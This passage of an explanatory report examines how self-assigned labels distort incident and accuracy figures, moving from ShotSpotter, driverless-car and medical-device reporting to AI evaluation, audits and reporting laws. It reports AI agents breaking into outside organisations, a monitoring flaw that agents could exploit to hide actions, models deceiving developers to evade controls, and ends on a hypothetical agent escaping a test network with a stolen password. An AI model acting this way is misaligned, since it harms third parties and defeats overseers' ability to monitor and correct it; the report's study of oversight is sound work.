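The 9.1% share is calculated as if police had found no evidence of a gun crime in any case with a missing outcome. Matthews and colleagues also state that police found no such evidence in the other 45,620 cases, although nobody had recorded what police found in 8,346 of them. If all 8,346 had involved gun crimes, the share would be 25.7%. The true share is probably much nearer the lower figure, but the records don't rule out the higher one. The inspectors also kept 8,379 events that the city's database had marked as duplicates, because they wanted to know what followed each alert,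 so several alerts about one shooting would count separately.

New York's police use three labels after their first visit to the scene. The Comptroller counted them for June 2023.

| Label | Meaning | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Police had evidence of a shooting, such as a victim, a witness, video or shell casings | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | Police lacked the evidence to say whether anyone had fired | 771 | 82% |
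| Unfounded | Police decided that something else, such as firecrackers, had made the noise | 47 | 5% |

The confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20% across the eight months the auditors sampled. They picked one of those months because ShotSpotter's contractual score was lowest then, but the police department's log for 2015 to 2024 gives a similar average of about 17%.

An unconfirmed alert may still have been a response to real gunfire. If the officers labelled the other alerts correctly, between 5% and 87% of the June alerts were false, depending on how many of the 771 unconfirmed ones were. Even 5% is ten times the 0.5% that ShotSpotter claimed nationally. This difference doesn't depend on how the unconfirmed alerts are classified, because the 5% includes only the 47 alerts that police labelled as false. However, the officers may have misjudged some of those 47, and one month in one city can't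 establish the national rate.

Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024) gave the company's reply in *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report’s Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*. Clark is SoundThinking's chief executive, and the other two sit on its board. They argue that people who fire guns rarely wait for the police and sometimes pick up their shell casings, so officers often find nothing at the scene of a real shooting. The police department also told the auditors that evidence found later can confirm a shooting, although the department doesn't track how often this happens.

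These are good reasons not to treat the confirmed share as the accuracy rate, but they don't support a rate of 97%, because finding an empty street doesn't establish whether an alert was right or false. Bratton and colleagues also argue that the police would not waste money on a system that was mostly wrong, but a department that doesn't know which alerts are false can't easily tell whether it is wasting money.

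Critics have made the opposite mistake. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), Brad Lander, then New York City Comptroller, claimed that the system sent police to car backfires and other loud noises "nearly 87 percent of the time". His auditors had classified only 5% of the June alerts as such noises. Lander declined to register the renewal because it broke the city's procurement rules, so his decision is not evidence of how accurate the system is.

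The definition of "confirmed" also affects the company's claim that people don't report 80–90% of gunfire to the police. Of New York's 122 confirmed shootings, 89 had a matching 911 call, but this share doesn't measure how often people report gunfire, because a 911 call reporting a shooting is one of the things that can make an alert "confirmed". Shootings that nobody called about were therefore less likely to get the label.

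### Later reviews of gunshot detection

In Pittsburgh, the City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) rates 63% of ShotSpotter alerts from 2018 to 2023 as "productive", compared with 61% of 911 calls about gunfire. The auditors counted an alert or call as productive if it led to an arrest, a warning or a report, or if the police clearly indicated that no report was needed. In the full set of police records, 45% of alerts ended with "no report needed", 16% with a report and under 1% with an arrest. Most of the productive alerts therefore probably led to no report.

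The comparison with 911 calls is more useful because police labelled alerts and calls in the same way. They marked 25% of alerts and 24% of calls as unfounded, and wrote reports on 16% of alerts and 14% of calls. Police in Pittsburgh therefore normally write reports on only a small share of suspected gunfire, whether the source is a microphone or a resident. These similar rates don't show that the microphones are accurate, because residents also mistake fireworks for gunshots.

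Researchers in Detroit, whose study was still under peer review in June 2026, found that police recovered a firearm after 798 of 5,853 alerts, or 13.6%. Only two alerts led to a recorded arrest. Some arrests may be missing from the records the researchers could link to alerts, a problem the inspectors in Chicago also had. The Conversation's *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech* (2026) reports that the police chief credited ShotSpotter with 256 arrests in 2025 at one public meeting and 78 at another. His department did not explain the difference before publication.

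Some reviews are called audits but are not audits. SoundThinking's blog post *San Francisco’s Biannual Audit of ShotSpotter Technology* refers to a process that ended in March 2026 with the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Resolution approving the Department of Emergency Management's Annual Surveillance Report* (2026). The department that uses the system wrote the report. Elected officials reviewed and approved it, which is oversight but not a re-audit.

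A better test would be to fire guns and set off fireworks at times unknown to ShotSpotter's reviewers. The testers would know what made each sound, so they could measure how often the system missed gunfire and how often it mistook fireworks for gunfire. To estimate the share of alerts that were false, they would also need to know how common each sound was in a neighbourhood.

### When a self-driving car's failure counts

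California's reporting rules for self-driving cars also left much of the labelling to companies. From 2014, the state required companies testing these cars on public roads to report "disengagements", in which the car stopped driving itself. A disengagement counted if the technology had failed or if the test driver had to take over for safety. Drivers also take over for many routine reasons, so the company had to decide which takeovers were for safety.

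Google's first report covered about 424,000 miles up to November 2015. Its drivers switched off the self-driving system many thousands of times, but Google reported only 341 disengagements. For 69 of these, in which the driver took over for safety, Google used a simulator to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The car hit something in 13 of the simulations. This was careful work, and the public probably learned more from it than from a raw count, but Google designed both the selection criteria and the simulator.

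The reports were a poor basis for comparing companies. Baidu, a Chinese firm, reported one disengagement every 206 miles in 2018 and one every 18,050 miles in 2019. That put it ahead of Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, which reported one every 13,219 miles. But Baidu's 2019 figure came from only six disengagements in 108,300 miles. With so few, its true rate could have been anywhere from one every 8,300 miles to one every 49,000. The companies also drove on different roads and applied the safety test differently.

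In June 2021 the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system, or an advanced driver-assistance system, had been on in the 30 seconds before the crash. The most urgent reports were for crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle was towed, or a car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies don't need to decide whether the software was at fault, and police or hospital records can often confirm that such a crash happened.

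In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order. Companies got five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and they no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed. A fall in the number of reports after that date could therefore be due to the new rules.

A company that must report an observable event, such as a crash, can still file an incomplete report. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging.

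A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and did not find that staff had set out to mislead regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already accepted a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA. Investigators could compare the report with video of the crash, which gave them much better evidence than a count of Cruise's reports would have.

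Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA began to examine why Tesla had filed many crash reports several months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Companies can report only the crashes they learn of. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, and may look more dangerous as a result.

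Insurance claims come from people who want compensation, so the car company doesn't choose which ones to record. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with those from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had nine property damage claims, against 78 expected for human drivers, and two injury claims, against 26 expected. Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate, but even allowing for chance, the reduction in injury claims would be at least about 70%.

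Waymo's involvement in the study matters less here than it would for disengagements, because other people filed the insurance claims. But claims leave out minor damage that people pay for themselves, and liability claims depend on who was to blame, not only on whether there was a crash. Insurance claims are a good check on a company's statement that its cars cause less harm, but they are poorly suited to finding near misses.

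### Deaths that manufacturers filed under other categories

Manufacturers of medical devices have often filed reports of deaths under other labels, even though death is among the easiest outcomes to observe. When they report a problem to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), they classify it as a death, an injury or a malfunction. In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death*, Lalani and colleagues (2021) used software to search the written accounts in these reports for phrases indicating that the patient had died. They estimated that about 23% of the reports describing a death, roughly 31,500, were in another category.

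These manufacturers had not concealed the deaths, because the report narratives in the FDA's own database mentioned them. Some manufacturers may have chosen "malfunction" because they believed the device had nothing to do with the death, and others may have made a clerical error. The label still mattered because the FDA routinely reviewed every report filed as a death but not every report filed as a malfunction. Like Chicago's re-audit of police reports, the search by Lalani and colleagues relied on the narratives, so it could not find deaths that were missing from the narratives.

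AI devices may be harder to monitor in this way. Babic and colleagues (2025) found only 943 problem reports from 2010 to 2023 for more than 800 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market, and a few products accounted for nearly all of the reports. The scarcity of reports about the rest does not show that they were safe. A nurse can see that a broken pump has stopped, but when software misses a tumour on a scan, the doctor may miss it too, and anyone who finds it a year later may not connect it with the software.

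### Who noticed the AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face recognised the problem before OpenAI did, and disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents had probably carried out the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, alongside outside reviews by METR and Redwood Research.

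If Hugging Face had not noticed, or had preferred to keep quiet, OpenAI would have chosen the first label. Anthropic was closer to that position when it disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during safety tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the tests went back to April, so at least three months passed between the earliest test and the announcement. That interval includes the time it took to discover the breaches and any time Anthropic spent deciding what to call them and whom to tell. A slow discovery suggests weak monitoring, while a slow decision after a quick discovery would raise more doubts about candour.

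These cases also show how much the number of incidents depends on what is counted. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most people would call that one incident, but someone could count each agent's misbehavior separately. Anthropic's three breaches could be three incidents, one for each victim, or a single failure in how Anthropic set up its tests. Laws that define a reportable incident can settle some of these questions, but a definition helps only after somebody has noticed the event.

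### Why the number of incidents can rise when harm falls

An incident appears in a developer's published count only if somebody detects it, labels it an incident and discloses it. In the simplest case:

published incidents = harmful events × share detected × share of those labelled incidents × share of those disclosed

Suppose 100 harmful events occur in a year. A developer detects half of them, labels half of those as incidents and discloses every incident, so it publishes 25. The next year it improves its safeguards, and only 80 harmful events occur. But it also monitors its systems better and detects 80% of the events, and its staff label three-quarters of those as incidents, so it publishes 48. The number of harmful events has fallen by a fifth, while the published count has almost doubled. Recorded crime in England and Wales rose in a similar way when the police became better at recording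 it.

An incident count can rise because of more harm or better detection, and a developer with a bad year could wrongly credit its improved monitoring. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September 2026, but the announcement alone can't show whether its models were becoming more dangerous or its searches more thorough. It helps to know when each event happened, when somebody first noticed it and whether that person worked for the developer. If a new search turns up several old events, better detection explains part of the increase. If monitoring stays the same and new events become more frequent for the same amount of use, more harm is the likelier explanation.

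Incidents found by outsiders can also give a rough estimate of how many the developer misses. Suppose outsiders find 20 incidents in a year, and the developer had independently found 15 of them. That suggests the developer detects about three-quarters of all incidents, so if it found 60 in total, there were probably about 80. This works only if the incidents that outsiders find are no easier for the developer to detect than the others. The true number would probably be higher than 80, because everyone tends to notice an attack that brings down a company's website, while both outsiders and the developer may miss a quiet theft of data.

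## Audits and independent labelling in AI evaluation

Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents because the agents had attacked it. When a developer mislabels a test run on its own computers, there is no victim to complain, so outsiders will find the mistake only if the developer lets them look. They can repeat the test, relabel the stored outputs, review the reasoning from the results to the conclusion, or check how staff record, label and count runs, and each of these checks catches different problems.

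| Safeguard | Event missing from the records | Downgraded event | Case left out of the count | Figure corrected after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the test | Only indirectly, if the new result differs | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | Suggests which version is closer |
| Relabelling stored outputs | No | Yes, and gives an error rate | If the sample includes excluded runs | If the developer kept the first labels |
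| Reviewing the reasoning | No | Rarely | If the developer lists its exclusions | If the reviewer sees both versions |
| Checking the process | Yes, by comparing separate logs | Shows who could do it, but not how often they did | Yes | If the logs record every change |

Repeating a test produces new data, so gaps in the developer's records can't affect the result. But two honestly reported results can differ because of chance or settings, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 did, and nobody can rerun a year of customers' conversations. A repeated test can also miss behaviour that the model hides. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

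Relabelling is the only direct way to estimate the error rate of the labels behind a published figure. It doesn't work for a risk threshold, which is a single decision, so outsiders have to review the reasoning behind it instead. METR did this and learned that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", which more tests of the model would not have revealed.

Checking the process is the best way to find events that never reached the records. In the summer of 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. Auditors can also compare separate records. If the computing logs show 12,000 test runs and the results file contains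 10,000, the developer has to explain the other 2,000.

### An audit of 10,000 runs

Suppose a developer labels 300 of 10,000 runs harmful and publishes a rate of 3.0%. Auditors relabel a random 150 of those 300 and confirm 135 of them, or 90%. They also relabel a random 500 of the 9,700 runs labelled safe and find that 10 of them, or 2%, are harmful. The corrected number of harmful runs is:

300 × 135/150 + 9,700 × 10/500 = 270 + 194 = 464

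The corrected rate is 4.6%, more than 1.5 times the published rate. If the auditors had checked only the runs labelled harmful, they would have removed about 30 false alarms and lowered the rate to 2.7%, which is less accurate than the published rate.

These results also give estimates of the two rates that determine a published figure. The developer caught 58% of the harmful runs (270 of 464) and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones (30 of 9,536).

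The standard error of the corrected number is:

√(300² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 150 + 9,700² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 500) ≈ 61 runs

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 120 runs, so the true rate is probably between 3.4% and 5.8%. A more exact method, better suited to a count as small as ten, gives a slightly higher range of about 3.6% to 6.2%. The published 3.0% is below both ranges.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the "safe" runs, because each harmful run the auditors found there represents about 19 in the full set. If they had happened to find six instead of ten, the corrected rate would have been 3.9%. To halve the margin of error, they would need to relabel about 2,000 of the runs labelled safe.

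The auditors can be wrong too. If they mislabel 1% of harmless runs as harmful, about five of the ten harmful runs they found would be false alarms, and the corrected rate would be nearer 3.7%. The audit also can't show whether the developer missed the harmful runs through error, bias or dishonesty.

### Labels that outsiders can check

An audit of self-assigned labels requires the developer to keep the outputs, the labels and the labelling rule. The developer should also write the rule before producing the results. A developer that defines "harmful" after reading the outputs can write a definition that excludes its model's worst answers, and an auditor who applies that definition will find no errors.

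Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a way to build an AI judge that fixes the rule early:

1. Senior experts explain how they would judge real AI answers, and staff turn the explanations into written standards.
2. Other experts apply the standards to a sample of answers. A senior expert settles individual disagreements, and the team rewrites any standard that keeps causing them. If experts still disagree for good reasons, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary.
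3. The team freezes the standards and adjusts only the AI judge until its labels match the experts' labels as closely as possible.

The order matters because someone who adjusts the judge and the standards together can make a poor judge look accurate by redefining what it should find.

Goldfarb and colleagues report how well the experts agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Experts who judged whether AI answers about the news were neutral reached 0.72. Without that figure, a reader might blame an AI judge for disagreements that also occur between experts. Forum AI both developed the method and ran this test, so the result needs an outside check.

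High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two labellers who apply the same lax rule will agree. Labellers will also agree too often if they can see the developer's label or each other's. Two people should therefore label every run in the sample, each without seeing those other labels. Getting a second opinion only on runs that the first labeller called harmful would be one-sided, because it would not catch harmful runs that the first labeller missed.

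The auditors should draw the sample themselves, after the developer has submitted its labels. Otherwise staff could take more care over the runs they know someone will check.

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, focus on what testers should record. Each result comes with an evidence package that includes the settings used. Testers who combine several scores into one must declare the weights before scoring, and an unmeasured quality gets "not applicable" instead of zero. The framework also fixes some limits in advance. For example, an agent that takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20% or more gets the lowest safety rating, whatever its other results.

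A fixed limit prevents a developer from explaining away a bad result, but it also creates a cut-off like the pass mark in New York's Regents exams. An agent that acts unsafely in 20 of 100 runs automatically gets the lowest rating, but relabelling one of those runs as safe removes the automatic rating. Auditors should therefore check results just inside a limit especially carefully. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in practice.

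A good log records the first label, every later label, and who made each change, when and why. The developer can use it to publish a revision table. In the audit example, the table would show 3.0% at release, 2.7% if the developer then reviewed its own harmful labels, and 4.6% after the audit of both harmful and non-harmful labels. A reader who saw only the 4.6% would not learn that the developer's review had lowered the figure, while the audit raised it.

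Organisations that collect results from many developers can't audit everything, but they could re-run a random 2% of submissions. A developer who submitted one false result would have a 98% chance of escaping a re-run, so the penalty would have to be more than 50 times the gain to deter them. A developer who submitted 50 false results would have a 64% chance of at least one re-run. The scheme would therefore work better against habitual cheating than against a single false claim. The organisations would also have to label the new outputs themselves, because a developer's lenient AI judge would probably be just as lenient the second time.

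### Two proposals for outside checks

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched an organisation called AVERI in January 2026. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), argues that public disclosure can't replace audits, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It calls for outside experts to verify developers' safety claims and assess their practices, using secure access to non-public information. The paper argues against leaving this to a developer's own staff, because close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts and a company racing to release a model may press its safety team to approve it too soon.

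Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, while at the highest they check enough for themselves to rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all developers of the most capable AI. They also recommend that the companies closest to the state of the art reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

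An auditor who relies on the developer's logs can find honest errors and biased judgements in the outcome labels, but may miss runs that someone deleted before the audit. For now, a favourable audit is therefore much better evidence against sloppy labelling than against a determined effort to falsify the records.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures. This role is broader than the one in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. An auditor who can check only a company's claims will not examine the figures the company decided not to publish.

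Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, focus more on AI in everyday use. An independent verification organisation would be a licensed body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Whether a system needs such a check would depend on its use, so the same model might need one to screen job applicants but not to draft emails. Lawmakers would set the criteria so verifiers could not decide for themselves which risks matter.

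The two papers differ on what an audit should cover. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because testing one model in isolation can miss risks from the company's security, management or internal use of AI. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to apply only to a particular version of a system and a stated use, rather than to the developer in general. Both approaches are useful for outcome labels. Auditors have to look across the company to find out who can void a run or change a label, but an error rate from one set of labels is weak evidence about the next set.

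*Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could get more work if audits became normal. Kalkar and Chowdhury work at Humane Intelligence, which is in a similar position. These interests are a reason to ask for evidence that audits work, though they don't weaken either paper's arguments about developers' conflicts of interest. For that evidence, both papers rely mainly on comparisons with other industries.

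### What METR was allowed to see and publish

METR's agreements with AI developers show how much control a developer can keep over an outside evaluation of itself. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve its industry-wide findings. METR accepted more restrictive terms for its other work in 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes how those terms affected the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

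| Subject and date of publication | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February risk report, May 2026 | Redact the review or veto it | No redactions |
| Industry-wide risk report, May 2026 | Not approve or block it | METR published it, but did not consider the project robust accountability |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review and approve the post | No change to conclusions or tone |
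| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Redact non-public information | METR and Redwood edited the emphasis and tone, among other things |
| OpenAI's monitoring system, October 2026 | Redact sensitive information without METR being free to disclose it | A 61-page private report and a broad public summary |

METR called the May terms for the industry-wide report a meaningful improvement, but a month later it again needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The terms evidently vary by project and company, and have not improved steadily.

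Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the February risk report. This weakened the veto, because people would have noticed if no review appeared. METR received the supporting material on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of criticisms on 25 March and published its review on 8 May. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 about three months earlier, so the review could correct the record but came too late to influence the release.

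METR published two versions of that review, the original and one that allows for Anthropic's expected corrections, and recommends that readers use the original. Like a revision table, publishing both versions lets readers see each criticism as it stood before the developer responded.

The Hugging Face investigation came closer to failing. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have drawn their conclusions from an incomplete record.

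The evaluators stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said that they did not want to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. This shows that a developer can influence a report without asking for any changes.

### Embedded evaluators

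In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes what these evaluators would do. They would have access comparable to an employee's, which they would use to watch models during training, follow decisions about those models and talk to staff. That access would let them use all four safeguards. For instance, they could see a run before anyone labelled it and ask why someone later declared it void.

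Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter setting minimum conditions for independence. One of these, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, is that the evaluator has no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture appears to fail that condition because it and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports.

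By October the argument was about who would control publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were nevertheless seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, and that Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

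The restriction on new evaluators matters because Anthropic decides when an evaluator has earned more freedom. Even if Anthropic never blocks a report, a new evaluator has a reason to avoid early disputes with the company.

METR then received employee-level access to Anthropic for six researchers. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, examines these agreements in detail. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against OpenAI. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

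METR's assignment comes closest to an audit of favourable labels. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. This resembles relabelling the 9,700 "safe" runs in the earlier example. However, METR chooses where to search, so its results won't give an error rate unless it also takes a random sample.

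Apollo's publication terms are better than some of METR's earlier ones. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence but can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

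That rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it would also make informal pressure on labels hard to report. If a manager tells a researcher in conversation to void embarrassing runs, there may be no document for Apollo to find. HMIC had the same difficulty when police staff described pressure from their supervisors but couldn't prove it.

Staff may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

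Zvi welcomes the November agreements but argues they fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, and they can talk only to certain people. None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The agreements are best judged as a trial, since nobody has published results from them yet.

### Cost, secrecy and expertise

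Relabelling short outputs is less expensive than people who object to the cost of audits suggest. If two people each spend ten minutes on each of the 650 runs in the example, the work takes about 217 hours in total. But if each run is a long transcript that takes two hours to read, the total rises to 2,600 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

An AI judge can make the sample more efficient. For example, it might sort the 9,700 "safe" runs into 700 doubtful ones and 9,000 clear ones, with 150 of the 194 harmful runs among the doubtful. Relabelling 250 runs from each group would then reduce the margin of error from about 1.2 percentage points to 0.9 without any extra labelling. A poor AI judge would not bias the estimate, because people would still label a random sample of both groups.

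Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will always cost something, and that higher levels of assurance cost more. They also warn that if audits are optional, careful developers will pay for them while less careful competitors avoid the expense.

Secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing evidence than to publishing error rates. The audit of 10,000 runs can be summarised in a few counts that reveal no prompts, outputs or training methods. A review of a developer's reasoning is harder to publish because, as one of Reuters' sources said, the information that companies consider most valuable can also be relevant to a model's risks.

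Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model on them. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes secure computation, which lets an evaluator test a model while keeping sensitive material hidden. In one confidential biosecurity test, the secure computation took just over a minute. In another project, Google staff reported that the company could not see the evaluator's prompts. These methods address the secrecy objection for repeated tests, but they don't show whether the developer labelled its own earlier runs correctly.

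The shortage of experts is harder to solve. METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it did not thoroughly investigate Anthropic's assumption that automated AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that six people can't audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Six people could still relabel a random sample of test runs, but they would struggle to check every process that produces a label.

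### Auditors who depend on the company they audit

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it free access to their models. Some critics doubt that METR is independent, because it has links with people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. One of them is David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or the executives who run them. It has also criticised Anthropic's survey and found that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a risk threshold, which is evidence against simple favouritism.

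*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over the design of a test from control over the models, computers and money needed to run it. Across the twelve African evaluation projects it studied, evaluators who controlled only the design never achieved more than partial independence. In a joint international exercise in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. METR has far more money than most of these projects, but it also needs a developer's permission to study unreleased models or internal records.

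An evaluator may also depend on the company it evaluates as a potential buyer. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before hiring it as an evaluator, and Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might later accept such an offer has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with the company.

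Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but says that pooled or government money should fund evaluations in the long term. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors were both paid centrally and assigned at random. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own embedded evaluators, so even with pooled funding, an evaluator would depend on the company for its next invitation.

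## Reporting rules and laws for AI developers

An embedded evaluator works at the developer's invitation, while a law can require the developer to report an event. Under the main American and European laws, however, the developer is the first to decide whether the law covers that event.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows it closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect on the same day, according to LegiScan's *IL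 SB0315* (2026). In Europe, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Who decides whether an event qualifies | Who can check that decision | Maximum penalty |
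|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", within 15 days of "discovering" it | The developer | The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports it receives, and the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same kinds of incident, within 72 hours | The developer, though the deadline may start before it decides | An office in the Department of Financial Services reviews the reports, and the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
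| Illinois SB 315 | The same kinds of incident, within 72 hours of a "reasonable belief" | The developer | The state's emergency agency and the Attorney General review the reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A "serious incident", "without undue delay"; within 2 to 15 days under the code | The developer | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
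| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing | Not applicable | An outside auditor, if the developer hires one | None for going without an audit |

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. It is any of the following:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this "results in death or bodily injury".
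2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

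Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been hurt and nothing has been damaged.

A developer that reports an incident in California has to explain why it qualifies. If the developer decides that an event doesn't qualify, it doesn't have to tell the state about the event. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, so the required review covers only events that developers have labelled unfavourably. The office may also look at reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have reported OpenAI's agents itself, but the public can't report an event that only the developer saw.

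SB 53 doesn't specifically empower California's Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General to inspect a developer's logs. The Attorney General has general investigative powers but would need some reason to use them. A later re-audit would need records of the events a developer decided not to report, but the law doesn't require developers to keep them.

### An agent on another company's server

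Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills. The agent gets out of the test network, enters another company's server with a stolen password and reads some files. The other company hasn't noticed, and nobody knows of any harm.

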